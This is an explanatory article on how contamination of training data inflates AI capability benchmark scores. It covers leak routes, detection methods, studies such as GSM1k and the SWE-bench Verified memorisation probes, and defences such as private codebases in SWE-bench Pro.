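# How capability benchmarks resist contamination: private codebases, adversarial filtering and changing live environments

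## Why a leaked test measures memory

A capability benchmark is a set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. The tasks range from school arithmetic to fixing faults in real software. Each task, with its answer key or the tests that check a solution, is called an item, and the score is usually the share of items the model gets right. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and buyers and regulators use them to compare models. Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes a benchmark's items, their answers or close variants of them, and it makes these comparisons unreliable. It is hard to avoid because developers train large language models on text from much of the public web, where benchmark builders often publish their items.

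A benchmark is meant to measure something broader than performance on its own questions. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and treated each as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon of interest. In GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. Since the answers to these problems are already known, a model's score matters only as evidence of how well it would do on problems outside the set.

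That evidence is good only if the model's score on the test reflects how it would do on similar questions it hasn't seen. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. If the draw is fair, the model's average score on the test estimates its average over the whole population. A correct answer to a leaked question doesn't support that estimate, because it may show only that the question was in the training data. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, compare two students who both score 92% on the same exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other by seeing the answer key beforehand. A new exam would reveal the difference between them.

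Most real benchmarks are not random samples, even before anything leaks. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues used any random sampling, while 42.6% took at least some data from older benchmarks, and older material has had more time to enter training data.

### How items reach a model

The simplest way for a test to leak is as a verbatim copy. Its builder posts the questions and answers online, a web crawler collects the page, and the page ends up in the training data. Developers look for such copies by matching text. Anthropic described its procedure in the system card, the technical document released with its model Claude Opus 4.5. It removed training documents that contained five or more of a test's exact question-and-answer pairs. For longer items, it split tests and training documents into runs of 20 consecutive tokens (words or fragments of words) and removed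 any document with more than 40% overlap.

Matching of this kind looks for shared wording, so it can miss a paraphrase or translation that still reveals the question and its answer. For this reason, some of the work covered in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) counts both rewording and translation as contamination. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "semantic duplicate" for training text that has the same content as a test item in different words, and reports such duplicates in a training set whose makers had tried to clean it. Anthropic made targeted efforts to remove material on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, from its training data, but rephrased questions, official solutions and model-written answers remained. On one AIME question, Claude Opus 4.5 reached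 the fraction 27903/32768 and needed to add the numerator and denominator, which sum to 60,671. It wrote 237 instead, which is the correct answer to the question, and Anthropic read this as a sign of memorisation.

Items can also leak before anyone writes the test, through the material they are built from. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) discusses a set of 500 programming problems taken from public Python projects. Each item pairs a report of a fault with the gold patch, the original human-written code change that fixed it. For one item, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the problem statement did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved it anyway. Its written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which Django version had introduced it, and OpenAI traced these details to the project's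 public release notes. This can happen even if no copy of the benchmark is online. Angulo and colleagues give the example of a private genomics test that experts build from published case reports. Although its questions are secret, the test is contaminated from its first day because the reports are public.

Benchmarks also leak through public discussion. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that new benchmarks spread quickly to code repositories, forums and derivative datasets. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions blog posts that reproduce a model's working on test problems, and an online discussion of the right answer to a benchmark question about hummingbirds. Such a discussion may reveal the answer without quoting the item in full, which leaves a text filter little to match.

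Finally, a developer can tune a model towards a known test even if none of its items have leaked. If everyone expects a certain benchmark in the launch announcement, developers have a reason to train on many tasks of the same kind. Similar data can also build up by accident as training sets grow. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on copies of half of a set of murder-mystery puzzles. Its score rose by about 20 points on the other half too, but hardly moved on a different set of detective stories. The model had got better at the benchmark but, as far as the second test could show, not at detection. A lighter example is the programmer Simon Willison's test, which asks new models to draw a pelican on a bicycle. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) reports that an OpenAI employee flatly denied that the company trains for such pictures. Outsiders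 have to take such denials largely on trust.

A model can also find an item's existing solution during the test, either on the internet or in test files that mistakenly include it. Cleaner training data does not prevent this answer retrieval, because the solution does not come from training.

### Canary strings and training cutoffs

Builders who publish their test items can mark the files with a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find those files and exclude them from training data. BIG-bench, a large benchmark from 2022, has one in every task, as *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) notes, and many later benchmarks included the same string. Because the string is an arbitrary sequence of characters, it can also help detect leaks, since a model that can recite it has almost certainly trained on some document that contained it.

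Using canary strings is voluntary, and they protect only text that contains them. Someone who copies a question into a forum will rarely copy the string too. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, Google does not filter on canary strings and relies on other methods, which the post considers weaker. Someone with direct knowledge of Google's Gemini models replied that Google's approach is stronger, because it filters for the benchmark questions themselves, whether or not they are marked. The reply is right about unmarked copies, but canary strings can catch marked transcripts and discussions that a question filter would miss, so developers can use both.

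Reciting a canary string is also weaker evidence that a model trained on test items than it may seem. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, an earlier post on the same forum, reports that Gemini 3 Pro reliably produces the BIG-bench string and infers that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. But the string also appears in blog posts about evaluation, so a model can learn it without seeing a single test item. Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduces the string, even though Anthropic states that it dropped documents with canary strings, so at least some marked text got through.

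Another kind of check compares a test item's date with the model's training cutoff, the date after which, according to its developer, nothing entered its training data. If that date is right, an item written later cannot have leaked in training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, gives a knowledge cutoff of May 2026 and lists a test on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems became public after the cutoff. The answer must also be new. Angulo and colleagues describe newly written forecasting questions about events that took place before the cutoff, which a model can answer just by recalling the outcome.

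### How much a leak can distort a score

A small model makes the damage concrete. It is an illustration and not a measurement. Let p be a model's success rate on unseen items, f the share of the benchmark's items that have leaked to it, and m the chance that it answers from memory a leaked item that it would otherwise fail. The observed score S is then

S = p + f·m·(1 − p)

Without a leak, the model would fail a share 1 − p of the items. Of the items it would fail, a share f have leaked, and the model answers a share m of those leaked items correctly from memory.

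If model A has p = 0.60 and no leaked items, it scores 0.60. Model B is weaker, with p = 0.50, but 80% of the items have leaked to it (f = 0.8) and m = 0.6, so it scores 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.74. B leads by 14 points on the benchmark, although A would lead by 10 on new items. B passes A once f·m exceeds 0.2, which at m = 0.6 requires a leak of only one third of the items.

If the same leak had reached both models, A would still lead, 0.79 to 0.74, but its lead would shrink from 10 points to about 5. In general, a shared leak multiplies the true gap by 1 − f·m, which preserves the ranking but makes the models harder to tell apart.

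The least certain quantity is m. It presumably depends on how often an item appears in the training data and on what the model has to produce, since a multiple-choice letter is easier to remember than a page of working. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) points out that earlier experiments mostly used multiple-choice and classification tests, so it was unclear whether contamination has the same effect when a model must write out its answer.

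The formula also assumes that leaks are independent of difficulty, so that B would fail leaked and unleaked items at the same rate. Spiesberger and colleagues found mixed evidence on this. For problems from the programming contest site CodeForces, the chance of a semantic duplicate in the training data hardly varied with the difficulty rating. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, exact copies were more common among the larger puzzles. The formula understates the inflation when hard items leak more often and overstates it when easy items do. For example, if B could solve only 40% of the leaked items unaided, with its overall p still at 0.50, memory would add 29 points instead of 24. The formula also doesn't account for tuning towards a test, which raises p on the benchmark's own unseen items without improving success on other work.

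### Noise, saturation and lifespan

Chance moves scores too, since another draw of items would have given a somewhat different figure. For items that a grader marks right or wrong, the standard error of a score s on n items is

√(s(1 − s)/n)

On a 500-item test, a score of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.022, so the usual 95% interval (1.96 standard errors either way) runs from roughly 0.56 to 0.64. This calculation assumes that the items are independent. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the properly calculated standard error was about three times the simple one. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks they reviewed used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results.

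Adding more items narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the bias from a leak, because the interval measures only random error. On 500 items, B's false lead of 14 points over A is nearly five times the standard error of the difference, so it would easily pass a significance test.

A benchmark's precision also tells readers little about its coverage, the range of abilities, subjects and task types it samples. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, which candidates sit without calculators. Its questions therefore use numbers that are easy to handle, and a model's score does not predict how the model would do with larger numbers. Any defence against leaks that limits the choice of items will also narrow coverage.

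A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are near the ceiling and can no longer be told apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compares the top score with the fifth and treats the leading models as alike if the gap is within 1.96 standard errors of the difference. If the scores cluster well below the ceiling, the paper calls this stagnation, which better models may later undo. Saturation is not always a fault, since a valid test has served its purpose once every leading model passes it. But leaks can cause saturation early by raising all the models' scores towards the ceiling and narrowing the gaps between them.

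A benchmark's lifespan is the time during which its scores still separate the best models by capability. Saturation ends it visibly, because the top models all score near the maximum. Contamination is harder to notice because the scores can still differ after the lifespan has ended, but the differences now reflect how much of the test each model saw in training.

Builders have three main ways to postpone that end. They can keep the items, or the code behind them, away from anyone who might train on them. They can discard items that chosen models already answer correctly, whether by skill or from memory. Or they can test models on material newer than their training cutoffs or in environments that keep changing.

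## Evidence that contamination inflates scores

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders usually can't check whether a model was trained on a test. They have to infer it from how much of the test the model can reproduce, how much probability it assigns to the test's wording, or how its score changes when someone rewrites or replaces the questions. All of these methods can miss contamination, and some can also indicate contamination where there was none.

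### How researchers look for leaks

The oldest method is the text matching described in the previous section. OpenAI used it for GPT-3 in 2020 to separate clean benchmark questions from "dirty" ones, and many later developers did the same. Their conclusions about the effect of contamination differ widely. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, note that Meta reported that contamination could have raised its Llama 3 models' scores by up to 8 points on one multiple-choice test and 14 on another, while OpenAI reported very little effect overall for GPT-4.

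Training on reworded test questions, which text matching can miss, may raise a model's score a lot. Bordt and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) gained over 20 points from training on rephrased test questions. Matching also raises false alarms. In a large collection of web text, they found many matches for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, but many of these covered the passage and not the answer.

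Researchers can use membership inference to check for contamination without seeing the training data. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so a researcher can measure how predictable a text is to the model and treat unusually high predictability as a sign that the model trained on it. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) points out that this requires access to the probabilities, which rules out most models available only through an online interface. A text may also be predictable just because it is ordinary.

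Researchers can also ask the model to recite a test item. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* covers a definition that counts a text as memorised if a prompt shorter than the text can make the model reproduce it. Recitation is strong evidence of contamination when the model could hardly have guessed the details, but a failure to recite proves little. Angulo and colleagues warn that probing a closed model from outside cannot establish that it was never trained on an item.

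The remaining methods compare scores. One is to reword the items and see whether the score falls, but exposure to the originals may still help the model, and rewording may make the items harder or easier. Another is to commission a new test with questions of the same kind and difficulty. A model that does much better on the old test has some advantage specific to that test. This works only if the two tests really are equally hard, and good questions are expensive to write. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, report that GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions by subject experts, cost over $120,000 to produce.

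### A twin for GSM8K

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) introduced GSM1k, a new set of problems designed to match GSM8K, the grade-school set described earlier. Annotators at the data company Scale AI wrote the problems without help from any language model. Each annotator saw three GSM8K examples and wrote a new problem with a given number of solution steps, so that the mix of short and long problems would match the original. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem for which the answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this check, and 1,375 of those passed a further audit. Because models do worse with large numbers, the team then dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K, which left 1,205.

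Several checks suggest that GSM1k closely matches GSM8K. When annotators saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the GSM1k problem 21.83% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K or 4.36 from GSM1k, so GSM1k was, if anything, slightly easier. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed did about equally well on both.

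The models with the largest drop scored 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k in almost every size and release, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern less strongly. This consistency matters because a score near 70% on 1,205 problems has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so a small gap in a single model could easily be chance. These figures come from the revised paper by Zhang and colleagues, while Scale AI's web page for the study still gives a maximum drop of 13%.

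The leading models of the time, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these models may be good enough to solve the problems whether or not they have seen them, or that their developers may filter training data more carefully. They lean towards the first explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The formula in the previous section supports this explanation, since a model that solves 95% of unseen problems can gain at most 5 points from memory, even if the whole test has leaked. The lack of a gap therefore doesn't show that these models had never seen GSM8K.

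Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but the model still solved more than half of the new problems, so the gap didn't mean that the affected models couldn't do arithmetic.

To find out whether memorisation explained the gaps, the team measured how predictable each model found the GSM8K test questions, using the average log-probability per character:

(1/c) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here c is the number of characters in the text, and p is the probability the model gives to each token xᵢ after reading the ones before it. Models for which the test was more predictable tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p-value 0.03). The paper's abstract instead gives 0.36 as the squared correlation. Either way, most of the variation between models remains unexplained.

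Some models were exceptions. Among the models tested, GSM8K was least predictable to Mixtral-8x22b and most predictable to its instruction-tuned version, yet their gaps were similar. It was also highly predictable to the Llemma models, which had hardly any gap. Their public training data contains a few GSM8K problems, so a small leak need not inflate a score. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps, although the test was relatively unpredictable to it. Its developers had trained it with feedback on individual solution steps, which may have conveyed the correct reasoning without the questions themselves. Zhang and colleagues conclude that some developers probably collected training data similar to GSM8K or chose the version of a model that scored best on it. Spiesberger and colleagues similarly found that some of Olmo 3's public training data works like extra samples from well-known reasoning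 tests. So the gap measures every advantage specific to the old test, not only leaked items.

### What models remember of SWE-bench Verified

Memorization can raise scores more on harder tests. When OpenAI published its study of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. To build this benchmark in 2024, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems from the original SWE-bench, then kept 500. For each problem, the model receives a bug report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. It can't see the tests, and it passes only if the changed code passes all of them.

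Since progress had slowed, OpenAI examined whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the problem description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other faults. OpenAI chose these problems because a strong model often failed them, so the rate of flaws among the other 362 may be much lower.

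One of the flawed problems comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The problem's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A programmer could fix the fault, give the function another name, and still fail. In a problem from the mathematics library SymPy, the original change repaired three faults and the tests cover all three, but the description covers only one.

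Memory helps on tasks whose tests require details that the task description omits. A model trained on the gold patch can reproduce the function name or the fixes for the two unmentioned faults, while a model relying on reasoning alone can match them only by chance. A correct fix can therefore fail the tests, and prior exposure is one of the few ways to pass them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, including the Django task with the unstated `edit_only` parameter.

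OpenAI then searched the whole set for memorised tasks. GPT-5 received each task's identifier, description, gold patch and tests, and prompted three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Over 15 turns, it could adapt its prompts to their answers. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each answer added. Because GPT-5 had the solution and could easily hint at it, a second judge checked in the strongest cases that its prompts hadn't revealed too much.

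All three models reproduced a gold patch or word-for-word details of the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that the patch added to Django's login code from a short fragment of one task's description. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a code comment from the astronomy library Astropy and the four lines that the fix had removed. Gemini 3 Flash output the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change when given only a task's identifier.

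The study shows that the models had seen some of the problems and solutions, and OpenAI reports that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen. But OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model remembered or how many points of any score came from memory. The 31 near-impossible tasks make up 6.2% of the set, so if GPT-5.2 solved all of them from memory, they would account for 6.2 points of its score. The true figure could be lower, since a model can sometimes guess a conventional function name, or higher, since memory may also have helped on well-designed tasks. OpenAI excluded reasoning models from the probing, and these may use what they remember differently.

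OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the set and recommended SWE-bench Pro, in which the same probing found fewer and milder cases. This does not show that SWE-bench Pro is free of contamination. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which presents a revised version, states that its procedure stops models from looking up fixes during the test but does not rule out that they memorised them in training.

### How many points come from memory?

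In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave models a description of a fault, but not the code, and asked them to name the file that needed changing. According to *Cross-Context Verification*, the models were right up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time on files from outside it. The 53% shows how often a model can succeed using clues in the description and general knowledge of how programmers organise code. The difference suggests that the models were familiar with the projects in SWE-bench, though not necessarily with the test items, since a model could know Django's file structure from many other sources.

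Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, come closer to measuring the effect in points by disguising the code in SWE-bench Verified and measuring how far scores fell. The four layers of disguise reword the description, rename files, functions and classes (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reorder definitions within files, and rewrite the code around the fault without changing what it does. The task and its tests stay the same.

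| Model | Original code | Disguised code | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The figures for Gemini cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of a leak, so its drop probably overstates the effect on the full set. For the three other models, Chen and colleagues also tested each layer separately. Renaming lowered their scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the description lowered them by at most 2. In one Django task, an AI agent took 37 actions to find the fault in the original code and 217 in the disguised code, but it arrived at the same fix.

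A drop like this could also occur because the disguised code is harder for anyone to follow, since names carry meaning and `LedgerSuite` is a poor name for a database query. To test this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks written after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, which they take as evidence that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder. However, 19 tasks are too few to be certain. GPT-5.4-mini lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified, and the same proportion here would be only four or five tasks, which is difficult to distinguish from chance.

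Even if the control is right, the drop may reflect both memorised test items and a good knowledge of Django, which many professional programmers also have. Only the memorisation is contamination. Chen and colleagues looked for memory of specific tasks and report clear signs of it for more than 65% of tasks in every model. That count includes tasks where the model identified only the affected files or functions, which Liang and colleagues show models can often guess. The share of tasks where a model recalled the content of the patch or the tests is just over 18%.

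Some developers remove affected results themselves. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic reported in its release notes for Claude Opus 4.7 that it had searched three SWE-bench sets for tasks the model seemed to have memorised and left those tasks out of its headline scores. Others leave out whole benchmarks. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) calculate the average scores of their model Soofi S without GPQA or a group of held-out benchmarks that they withdrew. These exclusions protect the headline scores, but they don't measure how much any leak had added.

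### Can a model forget a leaked test?

Models forget some of their training data, so a benchmark question that leaked early in training may have no effect by the end. Bordt and colleagues tested this by training small models from scratch and inserting benchmark questions into the training data. They withheld 10,000 other questions and measured the effect of contamination as the difference in accuracy between the two sets.

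The effect depended on the size of the model, the number of copies and the amount of other training data. Four copies of each question raised accuracy on those questions by 15 points in a model with 774 million parameters, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter (the "Chinchilla" amount, named after a 2022 model). More data shrank the effect. In a model with 124 million parameters, 12 copies added 18 points at twice the Chinchilla amount but had no measurable effect at 15 times the Chinchilla amount. In another run, the questions appeared early in training and were followed by fresh text. After about five more Chinchilla amounts of text, the advantage had disappeared, even for questions repeated 144 times.

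In another test, adding four copies of four benchmarks to the training data of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. The result may apply widely, because many modern models train on far more data than the Chinchilla amount (over 10 times as much for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3).

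Part of the explanation is weight decay, a routine step in training that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at each update. If γ is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and λ is the strength of the decay, the direct contribution of an earlier update shrinks over the next T steps to a fraction

w = (1 − γ₁λ)(1 − γ₂λ) … (1 − γ_Tλ)

With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, w takes about 150,000 steps to fall to 1%. Models in the experiments forgot faster than this, so Bordt and colleagues use w as a cautious estimate of forgetting in models too large to test. They conclude that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and the largest Llama 3 model the first 10%.

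For the largest Llama model, a leak in the remaining 90% of the training data could still matter. Late leaks are the most worrying because, under the formula, their effect has fewer steps in which to shrink, and developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which slows the shrinking. After training Soofi S on 20 trillion tokens of varied text, for example, its developers switched to a selection richer in mathematics, science, reasoning and instruction data, where one would expect material resembling a test. The learning rate was 0.00001 over the last 62,590 steps on this selection. If λ was 0.1, weight decay alone would have shrunk the effect of an earlier update by only about 6% over those steps.

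Bordt and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They used exact copies of multiple-choice questions, inserted them only during pre-training (the first stage, before developers tune a model for use), and tested no model with more than 7 billion parameters. Models retained questions best when the copies were spread throughout training, as copies of a popular benchmark from the web probably would be. When a model trained repeatedly on the same text, some of the advantage from contamination never went away.

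Contamination may also affect written answers differently from multiple-choice answers. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* describes models trained on web text mixed with MATH, a benchmark that requires written solutions. According to the paper's fitted curves, even one copy of the test set lowered the models' prediction error below the level that unlimited clean training could reach. Lower prediction error doesn't necessarily mean a higher score, and Bordt and colleagues found that a single copy often changed accuracy by only a point or two.

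Because models forget some of their training data, a multiple-choice question that appears once, early in a long training run, probably adds little to a score. But forgetting can't be relied on when people copy and discuss a benchmark for years. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all still reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified after training.

### Rewording as a remedy

If a test has leaked, the easiest repair is to reword it. Sun and colleagues tested 20 ways of doing this, including synonyms, translation into Chinese or French, extra wrong answers and new questions generated from the old ones. They used five benchmarks and ten models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, and kept only models that showed no contamination under three detection methods. They then contaminated each model on purpose. In the mild version, they trained it once on the benchmark mixed with 20,000 other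 examples. In the intensive version, they trained it three times on the benchmark alone.

Earlier studies had often judged a rewording by total accuracy: if a contaminated model's score on the new version fell back to what a clean model scored on the old one, the repair had worked. Sun and colleagues object that equal totals can hide different answers, and compare the results question by question. Let H be the share of questions on which two sets of right-or-wrong results differ. They define two measures:

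fidelity = 1 − H(clean model on the old test, clean model on the new test)

resistance = 1 − H(clean model on the new test, contaminated model on the new test)

Suppose a clean model answers questions 1, 2 and 3 of a five-question test correctly, and questions 1, 2 and 4 of the reworded version. It scores 60% both times, but only three of the five results match, so fidelity is 0.6. If the same model then trains on the original test and answers all five reworded questions correctly, three of its results match those it got on the reworded version before that training, so resistance is also 0.6.

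A good rewording of a test needs both fidelity and resistance to contamination. An unchanged mathematics test has perfect fidelity but may have poor resistance, while a history quiz in its place might have high resistance but would no longer measure mathematics. Sun and colleagues found no rewording method that achieved both, and none was significantly more resistant than the unchanged test across all five benchmarks.

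Resistance is a strict measure because it counts every changed result as a failure. A model that trains on a few thousand science questions may learn some science, and its better answers on the reworded version would then lower resistance even though they reflect real ability. The experiment also contaminated the models at the end of their training, so they had no time to forget the questions. Rewording might work better against an old leak that a model has partly forgotten, but a benchmark builder would rarely know that this was the case.

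## Private codebases and hidden test sets

Rewording a leaked test doesn't reliably fix it, so many builders try to prevent leaks by keeping part of the benchmark secret. Some withhold only the answers, others withhold the questions too, and a few build tests on software whose code has never been public. The model still has to receive each question to answer it, so builders must also decide where the model will run and who could read the questions on the way.

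### How a private benchmark works

The builder first needs material that isn't on the public web. It can pay experts to write new items, license code or documents from companies, or use its own business records. Then it decides what to withhold. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues divide a benchmark into its content (the questions, the answer key and the scoring rules) and its design (what the benchmark should measure, and the evidence that it does). They recommend hiding the content and publishing the design. For the SAT, an American university entrance exam, the College Board likewise keeps live questions secret but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades.

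The next decision is where to run the model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face-recognition software on images that it withholds from the vendors, often even after the test is over. NIST can do this because the vendors hand over their software. The developers of leading language models usually keep theirs on their own servers, so a benchmark builder has to send the questions there. Truong and colleagues point out that the developer may log whatever arrives. The answer key is easier to protect, since the builder can grade the responses on its own machines.

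Secrecy also changes what a developer gains by tuning an AI model to a test. Truong and colleagues draw on an economic model in which an employer judges a worker on several measures, using one of two sets of weights without revealing which. A cautious worker then spreads effort across all the measures. By analogy, a developer who can't see the test items has more reason to improve the AI model in general. But the result depends on the economic model's assumptions, and a developer who knows a hidden test's format can still train on similar tasks.

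### From a code change to a test item

SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark from Scale AI, combines several degrees of secrecy. It has 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories (a repository holds a project's code and the history of its changes), which Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divide into three sets:

- The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories, and anyone can download it.
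- The held-out set has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source repositories. Scale AI keeps these tasks private so that it can later check whether models have become too closely fitted to the public ones.
- The commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases that Scale AI bought from startups. The company publishes models' scores but can't legally release the code.

Each task begins with two consecutive versions of a project, from before and after a change. The builders split the change into new or altered tests and everything else, which becomes the gold patch. They keep the pair only if some tests fail on the old code and pass on the new, and others pass on both. The tests that go from failing to passing show that the change did something, while the others check that existing features still work. As in SWE-bench Verified, a model's change must pass all of these tests.

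Deng and colleagues left out very small changes. The average gold patch alters 107.4 lines in 4.1 files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need only one or two lines changed. Engineers then built a self-contained software environment for each task and ran the tests on the gold patch several times, discarding tasks with inconsistent results. Other reviewers removed tests that were too broad or irrelevant to the task description.

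Writing the descriptions took the most human work. Programmers often leave only a brief note about a change, so the writers pieced together a problem statement from notes and discussions. They also added a list of requirements based on the tests and the gold patch and, where necessary, the names of the functions and classes that the tests expect.

One task, from the online book catalogue Open Library, is to add Google Books as a backup source of data. The requirements include the name of the function that must fetch the data, `stage_from_google_books`, and a rule that if Google returns more than one match for a book, the program must log a warning and skip it. The pylint task described earlier lacked this kind of detail.

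Deng and colleagues removed these additions to measure their effect. GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the fall to tests that reject valid solutions when the description doesn't specify the expected details. Scores may also have fallen because, without the list of requirements, the models had to work out what to build, as working programmers often do. With the list included, the benchmark measures how well a model carries out a detailed specification more than how well it handles a vague request.

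The requirements probably also help against contamination. If the description gives the function name, a model that has memorized the gold patch has less of an advantage over one that hasn't. But the checks missed many faults, and in July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

### The copyleft argument

All 23 open-source repositories in the public and held-out sets have strong copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL). Permissive licences let companies use code in closed products with few conditions, but copyleft licences generally require anyone who distributes a program built on the code to offer that program's source code on the same terms. Deng and colleagues argue that this creates a legal barrier to using the code in commercial training data. Scale AI goes further in its launch post, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), and says that models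 haven't been trained on the benchmark's code.

That claim is too strong for the open-source part, because a copyleft licence deters developers only if they check it and believe that training on the code could oblige them to release something. The obligation applies to works derived from the code, and whether a trained model is such a work is legally disputed. A developer who thinks it isn't has little reason to exclude the code. A licence also doesn't stop a web crawler from collecting the files.

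OpenAI found milder signs of memorisation in SWE-bench Pro, which is consistent with copyleft keeping some of the code out of training data but could have other causes. For example, the projects may be less widely copied than Django, and a 107-line patch is harder to memorise than a two-line one.

The held-out set has the same weakness. Its repositories are public too, so a model may have seen the gold patch in the project's history. Only the choice of changes and the written descriptions are secret. The set can still help detect whether a model was trained on the 731 published tasks, because such a model should do better on them than on the 858 similar held-out tasks, just as some models did better on GSM8K than on GSM1k. But outsiders can't make this comparison, because Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard covers the public tasks and will not include held-out results.

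The commercial set is protected because its code was not public, so that protection doesn't depend on how developers treat licences.

### Public and commercial scores

Since the benchmark's release, models have scored lower on the commercial set than on the public set. The 2025 figures below come from Deng and colleagues. Morph, a company that sells services for AI coding agents, copied the 2026 commercial scores from Scale AI's leaderboard on 14 September 2026 and listed them beside the public scores.

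| Year | Model | Public | Commercial | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| 2025 | GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |
| 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |
| 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
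| 2026 | Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |

The 2026 rows include only models that used the same agent software, mini-swe-agent, on both sets. An agent's software and working limits can change its score more than the choice of test set does. In the 2025 public runs above, each model was limited to 50 turns and $2 per task. Scale AI later published results on the public set with up to 250 turns and no cost limit. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% under the tighter limits, but Scale Labs' public leaderboard now lists it at 42.7%.

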